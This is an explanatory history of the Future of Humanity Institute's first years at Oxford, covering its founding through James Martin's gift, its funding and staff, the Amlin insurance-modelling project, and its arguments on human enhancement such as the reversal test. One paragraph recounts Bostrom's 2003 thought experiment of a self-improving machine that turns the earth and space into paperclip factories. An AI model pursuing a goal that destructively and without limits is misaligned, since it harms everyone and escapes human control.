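# The Future of Humanity Institute's first years at Oxford, 2005 to 2013

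## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and how did it begin?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. It was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, but its members also came from neuroscience, computer science, mathematics and economics. Between 2005 and 2013 they wrote about the ethics of using technology to improve human beings, the chance that humanity might destroy itself, copying brains into computers, and how to reason about events that have never happened. From about 2011 they focused increasingly on artificial intelligence (AI).

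A body with that agenda had poor odds of existing at all. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, lists what academic funders like to see: prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home. FHI began with none of these. (Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, was one of its first employees. He wrote the history as an "epitaph" and warns readers that it is neither unbiased nor complete.)

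The philosophy faculty was also an odd home for FHI. Oxford's philosophers were known for work in fields such as ancient philosophy, logic and the philosophy of language. Applied ethics was newer there. Oxford set up its programme in the subject only in 2003, on a modest budget, according to the November 2006 issue of the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences' *BEP Newsletter*. A faculty of this kind hires people to teach settled subjects and judges them by their papers in leading journals. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Tom Ough quotes Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, as saying that FHI instead valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom told Ough that the faculty thought in terms of replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another forty years later, while he wanted to change topics as the questions changed. Both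 men were looking back on a relationship that had gone bad, so they probably exaggerated somewhat. The mismatch mattered much less in the early years, and Oxford's slowness had some benefits. In a 2018 poem about FHI, Bostrom credited the university's inefficiency with leaving "spaces and hiding places" where strange things could grow.

### Nick Bostrom before 2005

Bostrom, born in 1973, trained in several disciplines. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that in 1989 Bostrom took a library book of nineteenth-century German philosophy to a favourite forest clearing, came away exhilarated by how much there was to learn, and left school to work through the syllabus at home. According to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, he finished a first degree in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and AI at Gothenburg in 1994. He then took a master's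 in philosophy and physics at Stockholm, studied astrophysics and computational neuroscience at King's College London, and completed a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics in 2000. He lectured at Yale for two years before coming to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2003 on a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship. When the money for FHI appeared, he was 32 and in the last year of his fellowship, which ended in 2005.

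Bostrom also learned by email, through the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists he joined in the 1990s. Transhumanism is the view that people may, and should, use technology to go beyond the present limits of human health, mind and lifespan. Most medicine aims to return sick people to normal, but a transhumanist would also welcome a drug that sharpened the memory of healthy adults, or a treatment that stopped ageing. The Extropians took their name from the opposite of "entropy", the tendency of things to run down. Their members included Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who often corresponded with Bostrom. In 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

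FHI drew its first subject and some of its people from this circle, which also influenced how Bostrom thought about disaster. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* dealt with dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently cut off its potential, including nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Ough describes the worry as being about what might interrupt the ascent to a transhuman future. The technologies Bostrom hoped for were therefore also high on his list of threats, and FHI continued to see them as both.

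The machine intelligence he had in mind was superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every field. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every human. Because the definition concerns only performance, a superintelligence might or might not be conscious or kind.

Two more ideas run through his papers of these years and through almost everything FHI published later. One is expected value, which is a way of comparing gambles. Take each possible outcome of a choice, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results:

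expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A project with a one in a hundred chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of 50 lives, so by this measure it is better than a project that is certain to save 40. Insurers routinely reason this way, but philosophers disagree about whether the rule still holds when the probability is minute and the stakes are enormous. Bostrom applied it to such cases. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that the future could contain so much happiness that any delay in reaching it is a vast loss.

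The other idea is the utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. For each action it could take, an agent with a utility function multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total. If three outcomes score 0, 6 and 10, the agent will prefer a certain 6 to a coin toss between 0 and 10, because the toss averages only 5. Doubling every number or adding ten to each doesn't change its choices, because only the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter. Economists use utility functions to describe people. A person's numbers usually rise more slowly as things get better, since a second million pounds adds less to a life than the first.

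The mathematics doesn't require a utility function to measure anything worthwhile. Bostrom made this point in 2003 with a machine whose task is to make paperclips. Its utility function counts paperclips, which is mathematically valid. If the machine can improve itself in the service of that goal, he wrote, it will end up turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. The same year, he published his argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. FHI's future director had published much of its later programme before the institute existed.

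### James Martin's gift

James Martin (1933–2013) grew up in Ashby-de-la-Zouch, a small town in the English Midlands, the only child of a clerical worker. He studied physics at Oxford on a scholarship, joined IBM, and by the 1960s was known as an expert on complex systems (Los Angeles Times, 2013). He grew rich by writing, lecturing and consulting on information technology, and in 1997 he bought his own island in Bermuda. His best-known book, *The Wired Society*, predicted in the late 1970s much of how computers and networks would change daily life.

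By the time he turned to philanthropy, Martin thought researchers had become too narrow. The Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* lists among his main concerns that people with deep skills in one field were losing the ability to think in the wider contexts that large problems require. He also believed that the twenty-first century would make or break humanity and, as he said in Times Higher Education's *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure*, subscribed to the theory of a technological "singularity", in which advances in computing eventually drive change faster than people can foresee. These views made him a very sympathetic donor for Bostrom.

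In June 2005 Martin funded a new interdisciplinary body at Oxford, the James Martin 21st Century School, later renamed the Oxford Martin School. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) put the gift at £60 million, then about $100 million. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* gave the same sum and reported that, once invested, it should yield about £3 million a year for research in perpetuity. Later accounts give a higher figure, and Ough puts it at more than £70 million, at that time the largest benefaction in Oxford's nine centuries. FHI received a small part of the gift.

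Some of the story of how the institute got its funding is well established, but this part is Bostrom's recollection after twenty years. He had already come across Martin when he learned through Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom hoped the plan could include his own subjects, so he made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors.

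The least certain part of the founding story is a dinner. According to FHI lore, Oxford liked to seat its large donors next to exciting academics, and on one such evening Bostrom talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism and won him over. An FHI veteran told Ough that Martin was "blown away". Bostrom can no longer say which dinner happened when, insists there was no single turning point, and cannot ask Martin. The anecdote may well be true in outline, but the grant makes sense without it. Martin was looking for people who would think across disciplines about what could go wrong this century, and Bostrom had published on that question three years earlier.

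Savulescu, who had passed on the tip, also led a project of his own, the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, which won money from the same gift. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy thus gained two Martin-funded groups at once, both interested in human enhancement.

The grant to FHI ran for three years. Times Higher Education (2005) reported that the school was funding nearly all its institutes for that long, on the strength of project outlines with defined objectives, so the short term was not a sign of particular caution about FHI. The institute lasted nineteen years, and "three-year project" became a joke among its staff.

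### June, October or November 2005?

Accounts of the founding give different months, and each probably marks a different event. The Timelines Wiki dates the institute from June 2005, the month of Martin's gift. The school's support for the philosophers also seems to have formally begun then, because the Institute for Science and Ethics, as Savulescu's programme was later called, gives the same month as the start of its own Martin funding. Hiring followed at once. Sandberg came to Oxford for his interview in July and started work in January 2006.

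By October the Future of Humanity Institute had a website with a mission statement. On an earlier, undated page, it called itself "newly established", used the abbreviation OXFHI, and promised that job advertisements would appear soon. That page may well date from the summer.

FHI's first achievements report covers November 2005 to July 2007, so November 2005 most likely marks the start of the work the institute had to account for. The closest thing to an opening ceremony was a joint party that FHI and Savulescu's group gave at St Cross College on 4 October 2006, with Martin as a guest.

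### The setting

FHI answered to two bodies with different expectations. The Faculty of Philosophy was its academic home, and faculty staff interviewed its candidates, while the Martin School funded it. At first the school hardly existed as a physical place, and an Oxford press officer told Guinnessy that it was "a virtual school in a way". The plan was for a hub of a director, a small staff and about ten fellows, with research institutes as the spokes, including groups on ageing, environmental change and the future of the mind.

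Within that wheel, as Sandberg describes it, the other institutes worked on specific problems while FHI looked for long-term issues that affected all of them. The school's first director, Ian Goldin, also asked every group "so what?", a question funders seldom put to philosophers. Researchers had to do good work and explain how it might change anything. In return, the school backed work that other funders avoided. *Ideas into Action*, the Oxford Martin School's review of its first ten years, lists among the conditions for support that the research "could not have been undertaken without" it. FHI's lack of any other natural funder, a handicap elsewhere, therefore helped it qualify.

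The third neighbour was the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded in 2003. FHI developed partly inside it. Heather Bradshaw-Martin, who then worked at the centre, helped set up the institute, and a page survives from the notebook where she tried out names for it. The two groups shared offices in Littlegate House, a maze-like block on St Ebbe's Street that housed small university units. The building was ugly, and plastic insulation over the windows spoiled the view of Pembroke College's garden. FHI stayed there until 2021.

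The ties were intellectual as well. The June 2006 issue of the *BEP Newsletter*, published by the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, announced the third term of a weekly graduate seminar on topics relevant to both Martin projects, so the seminar must have begun in the autumn of 2005, before FHI had much staff. Discussions in that first term helped to shape a book on human enhancement that Savulescu and Bostrom were editing together. Bostrom also lodged in the house of Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the age, and in late 2006 joined a reading group on the draft of Parfit's next book. FHI was connected to Oxford philosophy from the start, however odd its topics looked.

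### What it set out to study

The institute's first web page, which is undated, lists four programmes. One, on global catastrophic risks, covered which threats to the species are the largest, how probable they are, and whether there are cheap ways to reduce them. Another, on "maximizing human potential", covered how science and medicine might improve thinking, mood and healthy lifespan. A third was about what different people and cultures think of such changes, and whether biases distort their judgement. The last dealt with the impact of radical technologies, including AI and molecular manufacturing (building things atom by atom), as well as the simulation argument.

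When Bostrom gave a welcome speech for the institute, probably at the party of October 2006, he named three streams of work instead: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying big questions. He had in effect merged the two programmes on enhancement. Method, which the web page had covered only in a question or two within other programmes, was now a separate stream. It had already been the subject of FHI's first international workshop, in March 2006. Giving it a separate stream made sense because the group's questions mostly lacked data or an agreed way of answering them. Sandberg remembers the three interests taking shape only gradually, with enhancement dominant for the first few years, so the speech may have made the work sound more clearly divided than it was.

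In principle, FHI chose its topics by a rule. Bostrom wrote in its first progress report, in April 2006, that it pursued "an opportunistic research agenda", taking up questions that analysis could advance and where new insight would do most to help humanity steer its course. FHI's first web page similarly used the phrase "high-leverage points" for places where moderate resources could bring enormous benefits. This approach applies expected-value reasoning to a research budget. It gives a group a reason to drop subjects as well as adopt them, which a department organised around permanent posts rarely has.

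FHI's public statements of purpose changed as its work did, and Sandberg reproduces them year by year. On its website in October 2005, the institute aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". It also promised to study how technology may change human beings and transform the human condition, which is the transhumanist question in neutral terms. Two years later the mission was "to pursue big picture questions for humanity", still with an emphasis on technological change but now also on how to respond to it. The October 2008 version, which Sandberg calls blander, offered "excellent scholarship" on those questions and left technology out. In 2010 "careful thinking" replaced "excellent scholarship".

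By October 2011 FHI was describing itself less modestly, as "the leading research centre looking at big-picture questions for human civilization". The same text ended by stating a goal more directly than any earlier version had, which was to make clearer the choices on which humanity's long-term future depends. At a strategy meeting that year, the staff went further and agreed that FHI was "primarily about improving the future of humanity". Three years later they noted that perhaps they should add the word "understanding".

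## Who paid for the institute, and who worked there?

FHI lived on a little over £400,000 a year, on average, for its first ten years. More than half of it came from the Martin School. Sandberg lists the main sums in a footnote to his history:

| Funder | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
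| One private donor, to supplement that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, an insurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

These amounts total between £4.2 million and £4.4 million, depending on whether the £760,000 includes the £225,000. According to Sandberg, the Martin School provided 60% of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016, and Amlin and private donors provided 20% each.

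The school's first grant and its extensions averaged less than £200,000 a year. The Future of Technology programme, which started in September 2011 with Bostrom as director, brought in about £400,000 a year to study long-range technological change and its possible effects on society. That brief covered nearly anything FHI wanted to do, and the institute grew quickly once it had the money.

Sandberg leaves the European Union out of his list of funders, though it paid for what he calls FHI's first major project. This was ENHANCE, which studied the ethics of human enhancement from 2006 to 2008. When the project's website appeared in March 2006, Miah (2006), in *Enhance Project*, described "a vast collaborative network" funded through the EU's Sixth Framework Programme, a large research fund. FHI and the Uehiro Centre shared the Oxford part, which may be why Sandberg doesn't list the grant as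 FHI income. If FHI received some of it, the Martin School's share of funding in the early years was lower than his percentages suggest.

The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the school's direct funding, while its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. The most likely explanation is that the earlier date refers to the original grant and the later one to the technology programme. The school did not intend to fund the institute permanently. In the school's ten-year review, Goldin called the school a "kickstarter" and was pleased that many of its programmes had become independently funded institutes.

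In the twelve months from October 2008, about half of FHI's budget came from the school and half from a handful of philanthropists. One anonymous donor gave £161,308, the Bright Horizons Foundation gave £46,072, two more anonymous donors gave £13,435 and £9,392, and everyone else together gave £780. These gifts total about £231,000, so the whole budget was probably around £460,000, and one person paid for roughly a third of it. A two-year postdoctoral post then cost about $200,000, so the largest gift would have covered between two and three researchers for a year. That gift was also about a fifth of everything Sandberg records from individuals before 2016.

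### Staff and associates

Sandberg stayed until the end, but most of his early colleagues did not. Rebecca Roache, who had a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy and had spent three and a half years in the IT industry, joined in 2006. She wrote about the ethics of enhancement, including how far human values depend on the kind of animal we are. Rafaela Hillerbrand joined that December to work on decisions under risk and uncertainty. She already had a doctorate on the ethics of technology and was finishing another in physics, on turbulence. Nicholas Shackel, a philosopher who studied rationality, arrived the same month.

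Sandberg remembers only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in these years, though the joining dates in the Timelines Wiki suggest there were briefly four. Hillerbrand left after 22 months. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's page on its former staff, she went to a junior professorship at Aachen and Shackel went to a senior lectureship at Cardiff. FHI could not easily match these good, conventional jobs because its funding ran for three years at a time.

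Then Roache took a year's maternity leave, and for half of the period from 2008 to 2010, Bostrom and Sandberg were FHI's only research staff. The gap had little to do with a lack of applicants. More than 170 people applied for one fellowship, which went to Eric Mandelbaum, who started in June 2010. Mandelbaum worked on the philosophy of psychology, including how people form beliefs, how they judge responsibility, and what John Locke thought about the mind. Little of this work was obviously relevant to humanity's survival. He left for Yale after 13 months. Sandberg writes that FHI's vacancies always drew great interest, but that the candidates often seemed too attached to narrow topics.

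It is harder to tell when Toby Ord, an Oxford moral philosopher, joined FHI. He published a paper on enhancement with Bostrom in July 2006 and another on risk with Hillerbrand and Sandberg a few years later, and by 2013 FHI's manager counted him among its key researchers. It is even harder to tell with Eric Drexler, the American engineer who made molecular manufacturing famous in the 1980s. He was taking part in FHI seminars by May 2012, but that November a staff member still listed him among the outsiders the institute dealt with.

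Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the manager, arrived in 2011, when FHI had four or five staff. Stuart Armstrong joined as a research fellow in September 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, both to work on technical AI safety. By November 2012 the full-time research team had seven members, its largest up to then.

The technology programme brought in different kinds of people. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organised much of FHI's work with AI conferences, joined because of it. The Timelines Wiki dates his arrival to 2013, but Sandberg has a photograph of a seminar Müller attended in May 2012. Carl Frey, an economist, worked with Michael Osborne under the programme on which jobs computers might take over. Their 2013 estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk became one of the Martin School's best-known numbers, and Sandberg calls it widely misunderstood. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher concerned with the long-term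 future, worked at FHI from June 2013 to November 2014. By the end of 2013, FHI had 13 staff and three active collaborators.

FHI also had research associates, who were employed elsewhere but joined in its papers, workshops and arguments. Robin Hanson, an economist and the best known of them, started the group blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006 with FHI's support. Yudkowsky wrote for the blog, which later gave rise to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astronomer, edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom and worked with him and Sandberg on how to estimate the chance of extinction. Peter Taylor had spent 25 years in the Lloyd's insurance market and set up the Lighthill Risk Network to bring scientists' knowledge of risk to insurers. Guy Kahane was deputy director of the Uehiro Centre.

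Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. That is a surprisingly high number for a director and three or four salaried researchers, most of whom arrived partway through, and work by associates very likely accounts for part of it. For example, the Timelines Wiki lists a volume on Wittgenstein that Kahane helped to edit among FHI's 2007 publications.

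### How money shaped the research

Few funders in those years invited proposals on human extinction, so FHI applied for grants on related topics. Sandberg says that under ENHANCE, the staff produced the "deliverables" the EU required while trying to protect space for the questions they cared about. He admits that some research in the early years was done just to pay the bills.

In June 2011, potential donors complained online that FHI's work was too scattered. Bostrom blamed a shortage of unrestricted funds. Without enough private money, he wrote, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which forced the institute into less relevant work. He added that it would be unfortunate if donors then took that work as a reason not to give.

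The complaint was fair, but Bostrom conceded in the same exchange that FHI's output also depended on whom it could recruit. It could hire a weaker researcher who already worked on existential risk, or a stronger one who might ignore the subject once hired. Faculty members from outside FHI also sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg says that some hires had to be people whose work these colleagues would understand. Mandelbaum's fellowship, which carried the Martin School's name rather than that of a narrow project grant, suggests that unrestricted money alone did not guarantee work on FHI's central questions.

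Armstrong described how funding affected the staff when he answered questions from prospective donors in November 2012. He said that with more money, FHI would hire more people and give existing staff longer contracts. The money would also free them from writing grant applications or "slavishly following the requirements of the grants", and they would probably do more work on the risks of AI as a result. He complained that even small applications took a lot of time and energy. Asked whom FHI would hire if it could, he named Beckstead, who joined seven months later.

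He also explained that a promise to give every year until a fixed date was as good as a lump sum, because FHI could plan around it. Regular gifts without a commitment were less useful, since an institute cannot safely offer someone a two-year contract based on donations that may stop next month.

No grant covered Armstrong or Sandberg at that point, so FHI was paying both from its unassigned funds while it looked for a grant. In December 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in an online discussion of where to give, *donating to miri vs fhi vs cea vs cfar*, that keeping the two men had used up this reserve. He was trying to rebuild it because the money for several other researchers would run out in late 2014.

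About 80% of FHI's income at that time came from academic and industry grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that a competitive academic application had to be "lean and tight", covering salaries, perhaps a workshop, and as little administration as possible. The year before, he had been fundraiser, grant writer, press officer, conference organiser, office administrator and researcher, and Bostrom had lost research time to the same chores. The other 20% came from philanthropists and paid for what grants would not cover, such as public outreach, visitors and prizes for student theses. It also paid for one researcher who could work purely on existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh ranked the reserve fund first among the uses of further donations and new researchers last.

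In its early years, FHI could name people it wanted to hire but could not pay them. In 2018 the philanthropic organisations Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy promised it up to £13.3 million, several times its entire income from 2005 to 2013. But the Faculty of Philosophy had limited capacity to process appointments, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Sandberg reports that much of the grant remained unspent.

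### The Amlin project

In 2013, FHI made its largest compromise with a funder's interests, in a deal with Amlin. A grant had ended, an application for its successor had failed, and Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that FHI depended heavily on the deal to keep its key researchers and core staff. The Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced a three-year project that would pay for three full-time researchers and a project leader under Bostrom's direction. As far as Sandberg knows, it was the Oxford philosophers' first collaboration with industry.

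Amlin's question came out of the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when much of the mortgage industry had relied on roughly the same models and the models had failed together. Insurers also share models, because catastrophe models are expensive to build and most insurers license them from a few specialist vendors. To price cover against hurricanes or floods, a company enters the addresses and insured values of the properties it covers. The model simulates many disasters and estimates how much the company would lose in, for example, the worst year out of 200. This estimate helps determine how much capital the company should hold.

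Suppose ten insurers each use a model that has a 5% chance of badly underestimating hurricane losses. If the models err independently, the chance that all ten are wrong together is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten insurers license the same model, the chance is 5%. The expected number of insurers with a bad estimate is the same in both cases (10 × 0.05 = 0.5), so a regulator who inspected them one at a time would see no difference. Economists use the term "systemic risk" for this extra risk, which comes from the connection between the insurers.

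The main product was a November 2015 white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* traces the danger to the models, the organisations that use them and human habits. It argues that regulators can make things worse if they approve only the kinds of model they already know. Buying several models helps less than one might hope, because vendors fit them to the same historical records. The paper compares this to software, where programmers who write the same program independently tend to make similar mistakes in the same places.

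Some losses are missing from every catastrophe model. In 2011, floods in Thailand swamped industrial estates built on old rice fields. Thailand made a quarter of the world's hard drives at the time, and the models did not include the losses of businesses elsewhere that depended on the flooded factories. Lloyd's put its liability at £1.4 billion.

FHI's existing research was relevant to one part of the problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had argued in their paper on risk that, for very rare events, the chance that a model is wrong can be far larger than the chance of disaster it calculates. The white paper uses nuclear power as an example. Estimates for advanced reactors put the chance of a meltdown at around one in a million per year, but three major accidents in some 15,000 reactor-years imply about two in 10,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the accidents happened at older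 reactors, but age alone can't easily explain a 200-fold difference.

The practical result was a scorecard meant to give companies and regulators a rough indication of whether their habits were adding to the shared risk. Thirty people from universities and industry contributed, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). They included employees of the vendors whose dominance the paper described as a problem. Their involvement gave the group expert knowledge of the models but may also have softened the criticism.

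The project drew in people FHI had hired for other purposes, including Beckstead and Armstrong, neither of whom had come to Oxford to study catastrophe models. *Biased error search as a risk of modelling in insurance* (Beckstead, Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) discusses the tendency to look for mistakes mainly in results one dislikes. If a modeller rechecks every surprising figure but accepts the expected ones unchecked, the remaining errors will lean towards what everyone already believed. The same problem arises well beyond insurance.

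Ó hÉigeartaigh defended the arrangement on more than financial grounds. He argued that research on a respectable kind of risk would lend credibility to FHI's stranger subjects and introduce them to influential people. He also argued that the funding took nothing from other charities concerned with humanity's future, which had no access to such money. He wrote that he preferred to be funded by "companies that sponsor rugby teams when they're not sponsoring FHI". Sandberg later judged the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI eventually passed it on to a collaboration with Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

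## Why did it begin with human enhancement, and what did it argue?

FHI started with human enhancement partly because Bostrom and Sandberg were transhumanists who thought that sharper minds and longer healthy lives were worth having. Their neighbours at the Uehiro Centre already worked on the ethics of medicine, and the EU's ENHANCE project funded work on the subject.

According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, a team in Bristol coordinated ENHANCE, which covered cognition, mood, sports performance and life extension. The Oxford group was responsible for cognition. The organisers called the technologies "dual-use" because treatments developed for the sick were also being used by healthy people. Modafinil, for example, treats narcolepsy but can also keep a tired pilot alert.

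In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) defined an enhancement as an intervention that improves some part of a person beyond its normal healthy state, or adds a new capacity such as a magnetic sense. An enhancement in this sense need not be desirable; a drug that made people sweat more efficiently would qualify, though few would want it. The line between enhancement and ordinary medicine is unclear. In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, Bostrom and Roache (2008) imagined giving an 80-year-old the stamina and eyesight he had in his twenties, and found it equally natural to call this therapy or enhancement.

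Around the start of 2009, Oxford University Press published *Human Enhancement*, the collection Savulescu and Bostrom had been editing. It included writing by both opponents and supporters of enhancement, and Sandberg counts it among the standard reference works on the subject.

### The reversal test

Many writers expected bad results even if doctors could raise everyone's intelligence safely and cheaply. They feared that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder, invent worse weapons or oppress everybody else. Nobody can calculate the long-run effects of such a change, so both sides rely on intuition. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that status quo bias was distorting the critics' intuitions.

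Status quo bias is the mistake of preferring an option because it is the current one. Bostrom and Ord cite a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the unreliable supply, 58.3% kept theirs and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

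The reversal test checks for this bias. If someone thinks that raising a trait would make things worse overall, but doesn't think that lowering it would make things better, they believe the trait is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small change either way makes things worse. A trait that can vary widely has few such levels. It would be quite a coincidence if human intelligence were at one of them, so the person should explain why they think it is. If they don't, Bostrom and Ord say, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

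They considered four explanations that critics could offer. Evolution may already have set the trait at the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But people no longer live as their ancestors did, and evolution favors traits that lead to more offspring, which don't necessarily make lives better. Changing the trait may also be too difficult or expensive, which is a reasonable argument for keeping feet and inches in the United States. With intelligence, however, society would make the transition only once and benefit permanently.

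A critic could also point to the risk of unforeseen harm. Bostrom and Ord reply that there may be unforeseen benefits too. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans. The tribe could hardly have predicted music or literature. The last explanation is the view that morality concerns only people who exist already or will exist whatever we do, so creating cleverer people benefits no one. Bostrom and Ord answer that even on that view, people alive today would gain from a next generation better able to cure their diseases and support them in old age.

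The test doesn't support every change. If everyone grew four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would need adjusting and nobody would gain much, so a person can sensibly oppose both a rise and a fall in average height.

Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to address all four explanations together. In their scenario, a poison enters the water supply and no one can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage that lowers average intelligence from, say, 100 to 95. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds five points, and almost everyone would agree to use it, which keeps the average at 100. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and if people do nothing, the average will climb to 105. The question is whether they should put poison back into the water to stay at 100.

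That seems absurd. If it is, 105 must be better than 100, even after counting the risks and the costs of transition. A society that was never poisoned could also reach 105 by using the therapy, so it has a strong reason to use it. This version is much harder to rebut than the simple one, because a critic has to reject one of two judgements that most people find obvious.

The argument is still only about consequences, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Someone who thinks it wrong to redesign people, but not wrong to let a poison clear, can accept everything in the story and continue to oppose enhancement.

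### Critics of the test

One of the critics, Clarke (2016), was a philosopher with a post at the nearby Uehiro Centre. Clarke argues that the test needs rewording and is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they missed one way of meeting its burden of proof.

In the essay *Rescuing Conservatism*, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason to resist change. He held that when a valuable thing already exists, we have a reason to keep it beyond the value it would add to any calculation. A college might therefore refuse to replace a good old building with a slightly better new one without being confused. Jacob Nebel used Cohen's idea in a 2015 article in *Ethics* to argue that some preferences for the status quo are rational.

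This would explain how the present can be a local optimum without any coincidence. Suppose that an existing thing is worth 10 and that its existence adds 2 to our reasons for keeping it. We would then have more reason to keep it than to replace it with something worth 9 or 11, but not something worth 15. Cohen's view can therefore justify rejecting small improvements more easily than large ones. It is also unclear what a modest enhancement would destroy. A woman whose memory improves is still the same woman, and Cohen's attachment to particular things seems to apply better to replacing people than to helping them.

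Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, raised an objection that the reversal test mostly does not address. In *The Case against Perfection*, first published as an essay in 2004, he argued that people should treat their talents and their children as gifts. Parents who design a child lose what he called openness to "the unbidden". The argument is also political, because people who see their abilities as luck have more reason to share the proceeds with the less lucky than people who think they made themselves.

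Bostrom and Ord concede that Sandel may pass their test, because he seems to want parents to have less control over their children than they have now. Critics usually reply to Sandel that medicine already interferes with what nature gives us, and nobody minds. He answers that healing restores normal human functions and so respects the gift. His position therefore depends on a firm line between therapy and enhancement, and Bostrom and Roache's example of the 80-year-old shows how hard it is to draw one.

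Tännsjö (2009) argued that greater cognitive capacity does not in itself make a life go better, whether we measure a good life by pleasure, satisfied desires or any reasonable list of good things. His argument does not rule out indirect benefits, such as cures for diseases, which were already a large part of Bostrom and Ord's case.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg devoted a chapter of *Human Enhancement* to evolution, which Bostrom and Ord had covered in a few pages. They began by conceding to their opponents that the human body is extremely complicated and that even ordinary medicine often goes wrong. They cited estimates that medical treatment causes 2% to 4% of deaths in the United States. If repairing the body is this hard, improving a healthy one ought to be harder.

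"The Wisdom of Nature", by Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, recommends asking of any proposed enhancement why we have not already evolved to be that way. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. The paper describes three kinds of answer that should reassure us.

One is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and around 60% in newborns. For hunter-gatherers who were often short of food, a brain that used more energy could be fatal, so evolution favoured brains that used less. People in rich countries have more calories than they need. If a treatment gave them extra mental energy and its only drawback was that they burned more food, the reason humans didn't evolve that extra energy would no longer apply.

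Another is that natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, which is not always what people want. When people want something evolution was never selecting for, they can succeed without being better engineers than evolution. Contraception doesn't spread genes, so no one is born with a convenient way to switch off fertility, but a fairly crude technology could provide one.

Evolution also has limits. It cannot make titanium bones, it gets stuck on solutions that only a large jump would improve, and it is slow. The ability to digest milk in adulthood shows the slowness. Suppose that one person in 10,000 carries a useful mutation that increases the number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*. In each generation the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + *s*. To get from 1:9,999 to 1:1 takes roughly

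ln(9,999) / *s* ≈ 9.2 / *s* generations.

This takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, with an advantage of 0.1%, and 92 generations, or 2,300 years, with an advantage of 10%. (Bostrom and Sandberg call the mutation recessive, but their figures fit one that helps anyone with a single copy. A recessive mutation would spread far more slowly at first.) Some populations have kept dairy animals for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, so the gene has not spread to everyone. Lactase pills do the same job, and the gene's incomplete spread is no argument against them.

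The rule is most useful as a warning. If a drug makes people better at mathematics and we can't think of how that would have reduced our ancestors' fitness, the drug may be doing something we haven't noticed. Geneticists found such a trade-off in mice. When they altered a brain receptor so that the mice learned faster and remembered longer, the mice were also more sensitive to some kinds of pain.

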